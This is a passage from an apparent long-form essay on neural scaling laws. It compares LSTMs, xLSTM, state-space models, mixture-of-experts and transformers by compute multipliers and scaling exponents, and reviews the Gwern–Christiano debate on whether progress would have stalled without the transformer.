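The LSTM layer would use this processor efficiently with about 300 passages at a time. But large training runs divide each batch among many processors. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 passages. One H100 could process such a batch efficiently even with an LSTM, but if 128 H100s shared the batch, each would get four passages, and the LSTM would use little more than 1% of their arithmetic capacity. With a transformer, each processor could still process about 4,000 tokens at once. The LSTM's disadvantage in training time therefore tends to grow with the training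 budget, since larger budgets pay for more processors.

Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping parameters in faster memory on the chip, or by splitting a layer across several chips, which adds communication between them. Newer hardware has made the problem worse. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, needed 133 operations per byte to stay busy, less than half as many as the newer H100.

The two handicaps affect different measurements. Kaplan and colleagues compared the architectures by parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues by operations, so idle hardware can't explain the gaps they found. The gaps must come from how well the networks learn and use what they have read, and the position results suggest that memory accounts for much of the difference.

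### How xLSTM changes the recurrence

xLSTM is a redesign of the LSTM from 2024. Its developers include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original in the 1990s. The version that Beck and colleagues tested removes most of both handicaps.

Its memory is a table of numbers, whereas the LSTM's is a list. For each token, the network computes a key and a value, as in attention, multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, and adds the products to the table. If one token has the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 2), and another has the key (0, 1) and the value (3, 7), the table has the rows (5, 3) and (2, 7). Multiplying it by the query (1, 0) gives back (5, 2), the first token's value. With keys of 256 numbers, a table can store up to 256 values without overlap, but beyond that they start to mix.

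The largest xLSTM in the study, with 7 billion parameters, has a memory of eight 256-by-512 tables in each layer, or about a million numbers. A classic LSTM layer of the same width would hold 4,096. A transformer layer of that width stores 8,192 numbers per token, so each xLSTM layer's memory holds as many numbers as the transformer layer stores for 128 tokens.

The other change is that the gates depend only on the current token, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its output at the previous step. If f2 and f3 are the forget gates at the second and third tokens, and we ignore the input gates, the memory after three tokens is

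f3 × f2 × (first key and value) + f3 × (second key and value) + (third key and value)

The whole passage is available during training, so the hardware can compute every gate, key and value at once and then add up the terms. After training, the network can still read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory.

### xLSTM against the transformer

Beck and colleagues trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Each run used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations, and together the runs used about as many as training GPT-3 did. The transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. The xLSTMs also alternated feed-forward layers with layers that combine information across tokens, so the main difference was that they used recurrence instead of attention. Most runs used a context of 8,192 tokens.

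At every level of compute in this range, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer, but xLSTM's scaling exponents were no better. With 22 tokens per parameter, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. At higher ratios, the two exponents were within about 0.003 of each other. (Like Kaplan's, these exponents are for total loss.) Taken literally, the difference at 22 tokens per parameter would shrink xLSTM's multiplier by a factor of 2.4 for every million-fold rise in compute. Beck and colleagues give no margins of error for these exponents, and a difference this small may be noise.

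Their results imply a multiplier, although they don't state one either. They estimated the best model size for each compute budget and found that the best transformers and xLSTMs lay close to the same line when loss was plotted against model size. If a compute-optimal transformer and xLSTM of the same size have the same loss, the multiplier is the ratio of their training compute.

| Parameters | Transformer, operations | xLSTM, operations | Implied multiplier |
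|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.6 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.1 |
| 2 billion | 5.9 × 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion (extrapolated) | 6.6 × 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 175 billion (extrapolated) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 |

These multipliers are rough because, with exponents near 0.05, a 1% departure from the shared line changes the multiplier by about a fifth. But their downward trend agrees with the trend from the exponents, which came from a separate set of runs.

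The advantage also depends on context length. For models with a billion parameters, the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.7 with a context of 2,048 tokens, 2.0 with 8,192 and 2.6 with 16,384.

The cost of attention can explain much of both patterns. By a formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention to earlier tokens increases a transformer's operations by a fraction of roughly

context length / (12 × width)

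With a context of 8,192, that is 67% for a model of width 1,024 and 17% for one of width 4,096. Attention takes up a smaller share of the compute in wider models, so xLSTM can save less. A longer context has the opposite effect. xLSTM's lead is therefore closer to a constant shift than to a change in exponent, and it comes at least partly from using less compute per token. A transformer in which most layers attend only to nearby text would also save some of this compute, but Beck and colleagues did not test one.

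The comparison may favour xLSTM in other ways. Beck and colleagues, some of whom work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, trained both architectures with a recipe derived from their earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. They tuned learning rates only at selected sizes, and say that full tuning would have taken considerably more compute. Their best transformer size grew with compute as C^0.575, almost the same as the C^0.571 that Porian and colleagues found before tuning the settings at every size. Better transformer settings could remove much of a twofold advantage.

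Even if xLSTM were only as efficient as transformers, rather than twice as efficient, a recurrent network would still have matched them up to nearly 10^23 operations. This is strong evidence that recurrence in itself does not make a network scale badly. It does not show how much each of the two handicaps held LSTMs back, because xLSTM changes both the memory and the order of computation.

Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. A fixed memory may be good enough for predicting most tokens but fail when a task needs an exact detail from thousands of tokens earlier, and Beck and colleagues left long-context tasks to future work. In their speed tests on a single processor, with 16,000 tokens of context, xLSTMs produced the first new token in 30 to 50% less time than transformers of the same size. The largest xLSTM then generated each further token faster than the smallest transformer,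 because an xLSTM's memory does not grow with the context.

### State-space models and hybrids

xLSTM is one of several recurrent designs that can train in parallel. Another family, state-space models, also carries a fixed-size memory through the text. The best-known member is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. In Mamba, the current token controls what the memory keeps and what it takes in, much as the gates do in an LSTM, but the update is simple enough for the hardware to combine many steps at once.

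Beck and colleagues summarize two earlier scaling studies of such designs. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that several architectures whose compute grows linearly with text length scaled about as well as transformers, which suggests a multiplier near 1 and no clear difference in exponent. Poli and colleagues (2024) found that hybrids, which mix such layers with attention layers, can do better than transformers, but that result could reflect either a constant shift or a better exponent.

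A hybrid's advantage would make sense if memory was the main weakness of recurrent networks. A few attention layers can retrieve exact details from anywhere in the text, while the recurrent layers do the rest with less computation. The best design may then lie between a transformer and a purely recurrent network.

### Whether scaling would have stopped without the transformer

In the 2021 exchange, Gwern described how he thought progress would have stalled without the transformer. OpenAI would have spent ten million dollars on a recurrent GPT-3 and seen it fail, and the field would have stayed with recurrent networks of under 100 million parameters. Researchers would have called the technology mature and waited for new ideas or far more compute. As evidence, he noted that no better recurrent network had appeared by then, and said that one could observe the counterfactual "by simply looking".

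Christiano replied that this depends on what other researchers would have done, and his is the better argument. Once transformers were clearly ahead, researchers had good reason to stop improving recurrent networks, so the lack of progress between 2017 and 2021 is weak evidence of how much recurrent networks would have improved if there had been no alternative.

Christiano also asked what exactly Gwern meant to remove from history. Researchers had used attention with LSTMs since 2014, three years before the transformer, and had begun applying it within a single text in the years between. For Gwern's scenario to happen, either attention must go unnoticed or nobody must try relying on it alone. Christiano found such scenarios implausible and therefore less interesting than what actually happened. Others have added that the transformer was less of a single leap than it looks, because the 2017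 paper combined several ideas, including running several attention steps in parallel.

Some evidence supports Gwern's view that this next step was not obvious. *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?* cites a 2017 study by Daniluk and colleagues, in which an LSTM language model with attention rarely attended to anything more than seven words back. Results like this led many researchers to wonder whether distant text contained any useful signal. Models learn long-range patterns late, so small experiments could easily have suggested that it did not. A laboratory that had attention and LSTMs in 2017 might have concluded that neither longer contexts nor larger models were worth paying for.

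The later recurrent networks count against the claim that nothing would have happened, because they show that researchers could have found a recurrent design that uses large budgets well. As one participant in the exchange remembered it, Gwern had once expected recurrent networks to hold up with minor changes that removed their bottlenecks. xLSTM fits that expectation fairly well if its new kind of memory counts as a minor change.

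We can't tell from these networks when anyone would have found such a design without the transformer, because their developers learned so much from it. xLSTM uses keys, values and queries, stacks its layers in the transformer's pattern, and trains with methods that other groups worked out on transformers. Its developers also knew that large language models were worth building, which nobody had shown in 2017. Even with these advantages, xLSTM appeared seven years after the transformer. Without the transformer, more people would have worked on recurrent networks, but they would probably have had less money and less reason to expect that scaling would help.

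A delay is therefore more plausible than a permanent halt. Nobody knows how long it would have lasted, but its length matters for the dispute about sudden progress. Gwern argued that the longer researchers went without an architecture that could make use of more compute, the more unused compute would have built up. Little would have built up in a year or two, but after ten years of cheaper and faster chips, researchers could have scaled up the new architecture very quickly, which is much closer to the abrupt jump that Yudkowsky expected.

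## Mixture-of-experts: the size of the gain

Estimates of MoE's compute multiplier over a dense transformer range from about 1 to more than 40. Much of the spread comes from whether researchers matched the models on the amount of training text, the total number of parameters, or only the compute.

### Inside one layer

An MoE layer receives a list of numbers for each token. The router multiplies this list by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. Suppose that four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router turns these into weights that add up to one, as attention does: 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the model uses two experts per token, only the first two do any work, and the layer's output is

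0.64 × (output of expert 1) + 0.24 × (output of expert 2)

Some designs rescale the two weights so that they add up to one.

The weights also make it possible to train the router. An expert is either chosen or not, so a slight change in its score usually doesn't affect the choice, which gives training nothing to learn from. But the weight multiplies the expert's output, so training can raise the score of a chosen expert that helped and lower the score of one that did not. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) also tried a fixed router that assigns each token to an expert by the token's number in the vocabulary. Even with this router, their models outperformed dense models at every size they trained.

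Without correction, a router tends to overuse a few experts, because the ones it selects early get the most training and improve fastest. The rest then take up memory without improving the model. Most developers add a penalty to the training loss when the experts' shares of the text are uneven. Others use an algorithm that reassigns tokens until every expert has an equal share, or have each expert select the tokens it processes.

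Developers can also cut each expert into smaller ones and send each token to more of them, which leaves the number of active parameters unchanged. *Granularity* measures how finely they cut the experts. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates the benefit with text on three topics in three languages. A layer that sends each token to one expert needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language, while a layer that sends each token to two smaller experts needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

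Using many small experts increases the router's compute, because it has to score all of them. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the router uses 14 operations per parameter per token, against 6 for other active parameters. In a model of width 768, scoring 64 experts adds less than 2% to the compute, but scoring 1,024 adds about 26%. Very small experts therefore suit wide models best.

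### Total parameters set a ceiling on the gain

Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 model, has 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, a ratio of about 21. This ratio is only an upper limit on the gain in efficiency.

A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would take about 21 times as much compute as the MoE model. It should reach a loss at least as low, since it uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model therefore needs at most about 21 times the compute to match the MoE model, and probably much less, because each token in the MoE model uses only a small fraction of the parameters.

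The clearest example is in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, again a ratio of about 21. After a trillion tokens, its loss was within about 0.01 of the loss of a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. The gain was about 7, a third of the ratio. The paper also cites DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, a ratio of 5.7. It performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, a gain of 2.5.

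### Why Clark and colleagues found a shrinking advantage

The first large scaling study of MoE found that its advantage shrinks as models grow. Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, including dense ones, with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. Every model saw 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They fitted

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N × log E + d

where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts (with an adjustment for very small and very large numbers). The term with c decides the outcome. For their best router, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the loss falls with E to the power −0.108 + 0.009 log N. With 100 million active parameters this exponent is −0.036, with a billion it is −0.027, and near a trillion it reaches zero. Clark and colleagues put the point at which MoE stops helping at 937 billion parameters for this router and about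 85 billion for the other two. They warned that these values depend heavily on the amount of training text and should rise with more of it. The extrapolation is also long, as their recommendation to use MoE covered models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters.

Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion: MoE always wins, and by more as budgets grow. They ran over 100 experiments with 64 times as many parameters in each MoE layer as in the dense layer it replaced, varying the granularity G and the number of training tokens D. Their formula is

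L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N now stands for total parameters. The dense version lacks the term with G.

| Fitted number | MoE | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| c, the irreducible loss | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| α, exponent for parameters | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| β, exponent for training text | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| g | 2.1 | none |
| γ | 0.58 | none |

By this formula, an MoE model trained with 10^20 operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many. At 10^25 operations, the dense model needs more than 40 times as many to match it.

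Krajewski and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fixed 130 billion tokens. MoE models need more text than dense ones to perform at their best. Enlarging the models without adding text leaves less text per parameter, which hurts MoE models more. Tian and colleagues give much the same explanation.

It is probably part of the answer, but the formula of Krajewski and colleagues doesn't support it, because the advantage still grows with model size when we hold the text at 130 billion tokens in their formula too. The table compares the two formulas for 64 experts of ordinary size. With equal text, the multiplier is the number of parameters in the matching dense model divided by the number of active parameters.

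| Active parameters | Compute of the MoE model | Multiplier, Clark and colleagues | Multiplier, Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7.8 × 10^19 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 × 10^20 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 7.8 × 10^21 | 2.1 | 22 |

The levels could differ because Clark and colleagues put experts in only every other layer. The opposite trends need another explanation.

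One possible reason is the range of the experiments. The models of Krajewski and colleagues had only 3 to 85 million active parameters, and the largest runs took about 2 × 10^19 operations. Every run used at least about 190 tokens per active parameter. The compute-optimal ratio under the formula is 44 for a model with 100 million active parameters and 20 for one with 7 billion, so the experiments did not cover the compute-optimal region. All models, dense and MoE, also used the same peak learning rate, although the best rate usually changes with size and architecture.

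Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, a study by several of the same researchers, offer a better reconciliation. They fitted more than 280 runs, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, to

L = a E^δ × N^(α + γ ln E) + b E^ω × D^(β + ζ ln E) + c

where N again means active parameters. The first term has the same form as the formula of Clark and colleagues, and the second adds the text. The number of experts can change both exponents, so the advantage of MoE can shrink as the model grows on fixed text and still increase as the text grows. When a developer increases both in the best proportion, the result depends on which effect is stronger, and in this fit the advantage grows with compute.

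The fit also gives different optimal model sizes and amounts of training data for the two architectures. At 10^20 operations, the best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best MoE model with 32 experts has 0.67 billion active parameters and is trained on 24.9 billion tokens. At 10^22, the best MoE model is still trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens as the best dense one.

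### The gain with tuned settings

Tian and colleagues worked out separate rules for the learning rate, batch size and model size of dense and MoE models. Each expert processes only part of every batch, and at large compute budgets MoE models did best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense ones. The team then trained over 300 models and made most of the comparisons at budgets between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations. To imitate common practice, they trained each model on more than three times the amount of text given by their rule.

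They found that the multiplier depends mainly on the share of experts that are active. With compute per token held constant, a smaller share always helped, down to the lowest they tried, 0.8%. The multiplier also grew with compute. Granularity had a best value of about 12 by their definition, which corresponds to 24 by that of Krajewski and colleagues. One can write their fitted formula as

multiplier = (active share + 0.016)^(−p)

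p = 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

The paper doesn't state the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its published results. Its 17.5-billion-parameter model has an active share of 3.4% and a G of 12. For that design, the multiplier is 4.4 at 10^20 operations and 7.0 at 10^22, rising by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute.

The comparison with the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model tested this formula at a larger scale, and the result was close to the prediction. Two details weaken this result slightly. First, the figure of 7 is the ratio of active parameters. Attention takes up a larger share of the compute in the smaller model, and counting it at a context of 8,000 tokens lowers the multiplier to about 6. Second, the models had different abilities despite nearly equal losses. The MoE model averaged higher on a set of benchmarks, 45.5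 against 44.0, but scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.0.

Tian and colleagues work for a company that builds MoE models, but their multipliers are well below those of Krajewski and colleagues. They attribute the difference partly to tuning settings for each budget and partly to the other team's sparser design, which used 1 in 64 experts, compared with 1 in 32 in their own.

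### Equal total parameters

Both studies let the MoE model store many more parameters than the dense one. A developer with limited memory may care more about a comparison at equal total size. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares dense and MoE models with the same total parameters and compute. The MoE model uses less compute per token, so it can train on more text.

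With 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 operations, the MoE model beat the dense one when it used between about 15% and 48% of its parameters for each token. It did best at 20%, scoring 0.0064 bits per character better than the dense model but 0.0049 worse than a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute multiplier of about 1.4.

The MoE model needed 4.6 times as much text to do this. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, training the MoE models several times on the text that the dense models were trained on once. The MoE models stayed ahead, though by a little less. Their lead shrank more on tests of knowledge than on tests of reasoning.

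The best share of 20% is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that 0.8% was better than any higher share, because the two teams held different things fixed. If compute per token is fixed, a lower share means adding experts, which requires only more memory. If total size is fixed, it means using fewer parameters for each token, and at some point the model does too little computation on each.

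Researchers still disagree about whether the best share of active parameters changes with model size. Li and colleagues found that 20% was best at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that larger models should be sparser, but Li and colleagues say the models in that work may have been trained too little. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a later study, fits total parameters, active parameters, training text and granularity together, and also finds that the best share falls as models grow. If it does fall, a comparison at 2 billion parameters understates how much MoE can improve a much larger model.

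| Source | Held equal | Compute of the MoE model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Training text, 130 billion tokens | 7.8 × 10^19 to 7.8 × 10^20 | 4.6, falling to 3.1 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Nothing but the loss, each model at its best split | 10^20, slightly extrapolated | 20 |
| Tian and colleagues, formula | Settings tuned for each, long training | 10^20 | 4.4 |
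| Tian and colleagues, test run | Training text, a trillion tokens | About 5 × 10^21 | 6 to 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Total parameters | 9.1 × 10^20 | About 1.4 |

### Constant or growing

In their account of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from MoE as a constant factor of 2, which they took from the literature rather than from training MoE models themselves. Chen and colleagues instead cite Krajewski and colleagues as evidence that the advantage grows with the budget, and list MoE among the changes that improve the exponent. They also mention newer work in which the gains from a sparse looped model, one that reuses some of its layers, grew with scale on private data.

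These readings lead to very different answers at 10^25 operations:

| Basis | Multiplier at 10^25 | Compute a dense model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, constant | 2 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Tian and colleagues, formula extrapolated | 14 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, as stated | Over 40 | Over 4 × 10^26 |

The largest figure is the least reliable because it extrapolates about 500,000-fold from the largest runs and depends on tiny differences between exponents. The printed coefficients, which have two or three digits, give a multiplier of 18 at 10^20 and 26 at 10^25. Most of this growth comes from the formula's use of smaller experts in larger models. With experts of ordinary size, the multiplier rises only from 11 to 14.

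Another problem is that researchers disagree about the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach. Krajewski and colleagues estimated it at 0.47, and predicted that an MoE model trained with 5.7 × 10^24 operations would reach a loss of 1.50. Gundlach and colleagues, who used the same collection of web text and the same tokenizer, assumed that no model could get below 1.9. If 1.9 is even roughly right, the predicted loss of 1.50 is impossible.

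A constant of 2 looks too low for current designs. Tian and colleagues measured a larger gain at budgets far below 10^25, as did Clark and colleagues in 2022 for models with up to a billion active parameters. A constant of 2 may be fair for the less sparse MoE models that developers had built by 2023, the last year Gundlach and colleagues cover. DeepSeekMoE's 2.5 is close to it.

If a model's ratio of total to active parameters stays at 21, its multiplier can never exceed 21. The formula from Tian and colleagues would pass this limit at about 6 × 10^26 operations, so the growth they measured has to slow down by then. In the long run, an MoE design with a fixed ratio can offer at most a constant multiplier, even if its curve looks steeper than the dense one over the range that researchers can test. The same applies to the 64-fold design from Krajewski and colleagues. Its ratio is about 43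 counting the attention layers, so a multiplier of "over 40" would already be close to its limit.

The advantage can keep growing only if developers make their models sparser as they scale up, and this has limits too. Clark and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding experts, and their formula includes a saturation point in the low hundreds of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants and leave its exponents unchanged.

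The multiplier therefore most plausibly grows slowly over the compute budgets tested so far and then levels off. For a design like the Ling team's, a reasonable guess is between 7 and 14 at 10^25 FLOP, though nobody has trained a matching dense model at that scale.

### Costs outside the operation count

MoE saves arithmetic by using more memory. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 trillion bytes, so it would need at least 27 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would fit on two, but it would perform worse, so the fairer comparison is with a dense model of equal loss. The Ling team's MoE model stores 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model whose loss it matched.

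Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that, once trained, has to fit in a given amount of memory along with the keys and values for 16,000 tokens. They counted a dense model as having one expert.

| Training compute | 24 GB (one consumer card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
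| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A developer with a small compute budget can fit more parameters in memory than it can train on every token, so it makes sense to store many experts. With a large budget and little memory, the developer has enough compute to train every stored parameter on every token, and a dense model is best. Someone who wants a strong model for a single card may therefore have good reason to avoid MoE, even if its compute multiplier is large.

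Communication between processors reduces the gain during training. A large MoE model has to spread its experts over many processors, so in every MoE layer each token's data travels to the processors that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Smaller experts increase this traffic because each token uses more of them. Processors also wait for whichever expert has the most tokens. Li and colleagues included the dense model with 1.8 times the compute partly to allow for the lower hardware utilization of MoE training. If an MoE model uses the hardware half as efficiently as a dense one, a multiplier of 7 in operations becomes 3.5 in training time, and a multiplier of 2 becomes 1, which is no gain.

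When the trained model is in use, the effect depends on how many requests the processor handles at once. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses 4 of them. For a single token, the processor fetches only those 4 from memory, so the model responds about as fast as a small dense one. For a batch of 64 tokens that choose experts at random, it fetches about 98% of the experts, but each expert processes only about 4 tokens.

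An H100 must perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory to stay busy. Each parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so each expert needs about 295 tokens. A dense layer reaches this with a batch of 295 tokens, while the MoE layer needs 16 times as many, or about 4,700. A company that serves many users at once can fill such batches and benefit from the saving in arithmetic, but a small organization with few users mostly pays for idle memory.

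### The four tests

With tuned settings and no limit on memory, the multiplier is about 4 to 5 at 10^20 operations and 6 to 7 at a little under 10^22. This is above Christiano's factor of four, though not by much, and allowing for less efficient use of the hardware could bring it back below four. When the models compared have the same total size, the multiplier is about 1.4, well short of four.

The mixture-of-experts multiplier probably grows with compute, but slowly and only up to a limit. In the fit by Tian and colleagues, a million-fold increase in compute makes it about four times larger. Over the same range, the exponents implied by the LSTM experiments of Gundlach and colleagues make the transformer's multiplier about 90 times larger, and that multiplier, unlike the one for mixture-of-experts, is not capped by a ratio of parameters.

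Dense transformers kept improving in every one of these studies, and a dense model should be able to match any loss that an MoE model with the same total parameters reaches. This makes MoE a way to get the same result with less compute, at least when memory is plentiful.

The gain from mixture-of-experts arrived gradually. The idea of combining experts dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied it to LSTM language models with up to 137 billion parameters in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. If the multiplier had reached 7 by 2025, it would have grown by an average of about 28% a year over those eight years, through many teams' work on routers, balancing, expert size and training settings. At the field's rate of tripling efficiency every year, a factor of 7 is less than two years of progress.

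In September 2021, Christiano judged that the effect of MoE was not that big. Five months later, Clark and colleagues published multipliers of roughly 3 to 5 that seemed to shrink with scale, which fitted his judgement well. Later designs have made his claim about size harder to defend, but they have not made MoE the kind of change he said would surprise him, an idea that makes a method scale when it did not scale before.

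## Whether an architecture can change the scaling exponent

The gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute only up to a ceiling, and the evidence that the transformer has a better scaling exponent than the LSTM comes from small models. Many researchers doubt that changing the architecture can improve the exponent at all. Chen and colleagues call this doubt the conventional wisdom, but claim to have found several changes that do improve the exponent.

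### Experiments in which the exponent stayed the same

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly error falls as networks train on more data. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents varied from task to task, but within a task they hardly depended on the network. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. The language comparison was between recurrent variants, so it doesn't cover the change from recurrent networks to the transformer.

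Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) came closer to that step in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*. Their machine translation experiments included models that were part transformer and part LSTM, and they again found nearly the same exponent.

Both results concern only β, the exponent for training data in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. An architecture could still improve the compute exponent by making better use of extra parameters.

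Gundlach and colleagues measured compute exponents of 0.093 for their modern transformer, 0.089 for their retro transformer, and 0.067 for the LSTM. They treated the two transformer exponents as practically equal and the LSTM's as different.

### Exponents set by the data

Scaling exponents may be stable across architectures because they reflect the structure of the data, which is the same for every network trained on it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) treats learning as the acquisition of many separate skills, the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th skill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.34). After a model has learned the first n skills, the reducible loss, which comes from the skills it hasn't learned, is proportional to n^(−0.34). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the reducible loss also falls as N^(−0.34),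 where N is the number of parameters. An architecture that stores each skill in half as many parameters has a 21% lower reducible loss at every size, but the same exponent.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) develops another version, which is geometric. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, and a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N cells. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the target by a straight line within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

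Neither version entirely rules out a role for the architecture. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) points out that 4/d is only a lower bound on how fast the loss can fall, and looks for ways networks can exceed it. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows how the architecture could matter in the skill-based account. If the number of skills learned grows as N^ρ, where ρ depends on the network and how it trains, then the exponent in the example is 0.34 × ρ, so networks with different ρ have different exponents. The paper is a single-author preprint without experiments on large language models, but this part of its argument is simple algebra.

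### Exponents set by generic mechanisms

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, have a different explanation. They argue that the exponents come from features that nearly all current language models share, and would be the same for a wide range of data. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It has three parts, each based on earlier work by Liu, Gore and others:

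L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here D is the number of training tokens, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture, but the exponents do not.

The term with D comes from limited training. A language model ends with softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. In most contexts only a few next tokens are likely, and as the model concentrates its probabilities on them, the training signal fades. In Liu and Gore's analysis, the remaining loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all updates. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the fourth power of the remaining loss, so when that loss halves, progress becomes 16 times slower. They replace time with D because a model that sees each text only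 once uses new tokens at every update. This assumes that learning rates and batch sizes don't change the relation much.

The term with m comes from limited width. A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the loss from this interference is also proportional to 1/m.

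The last term comes from limited depth. Measurements of trained models suggest that many layers do similar work, each making a small correction. If their errors are independent, the squared error of the average over ℓ layers falls as 1/ℓ. Liu and Gore describe another regime, in which successive layers act like small steps along a smooth path and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. The data they looked at favour 1/ℓ.

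A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and for a fixed number of parameters the loss is lowest when the width-to-depth ratio m/ℓ is c_m/(2c_ℓ). Because this ratio stays the same as the best models grow, N grows as m³ and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to 1/3, the compute exponent, αβ/(α + β), is 1/6. The reducible loss of a compute-optimal model should then fall as C^(−1/6), and a better architecture or better data would shift the loss curve by a constant without changing the exponent.

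### How well the predicted exponents fit

Liu and Gore tested the formula on 245 results from the Chinchilla experiments, as reconstructed by other researchers. They left out the ten with the least training text. With the exponents fixed at the predicted values, the fit gave c_D = 1,084, c_m = 381, c_ℓ = 2.98 and L₀ = 1.785. For a well-proportioned model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the fitted formula gives a total loss of 1.96, of which 0.097 comes from limited training and 0.079 from limited size. Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula gives 1.94.

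A stricter test is to fit the exponents as free parameters. The results were 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth, compared with predictions of 1/3, 1 and 1. The eight Pythia models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and free fits for four of them gave training-time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The width and depth terms are harder to test on Pythia because Liu and Gore had only six usable models from which to estimate three numbers. They also fitted a third family of transformers, Farseer, and got exponents of 0.30 for parameters and 0.349 for data. Together these imply a compute exponent of 0.161, about 3% below 1/6.

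This is good agreement for a theory meant to predict the exponents in advance. But all three families are dense transformers, so the fits don't show whether a different architecture would have the same exponents. They are also too loose to rule out a small difference. Liu and Gore regard a width exponent of 0.87 as broadly consistent with 1, and a different architecture could change the compute exponent by 5% and still be well within that tolerance.

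A bigger problem is that Gundlach and colleagues, Porian and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all measured compute exponents of about 0.09 to 0.11 for their transformers, well below 0.167. Underestimating the irreducible loss makes an exponent look smaller, which could explain part of the gap. Liu and Gore also expect their exponents to hold only for large, well-trained models. They note that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches early training, while the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. If the lower compute exponents come from models that haven't reached this later stage, Liu and Gore's theory doesn't yet apply to them.

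### Rankings that change with scale and built-in symmetry

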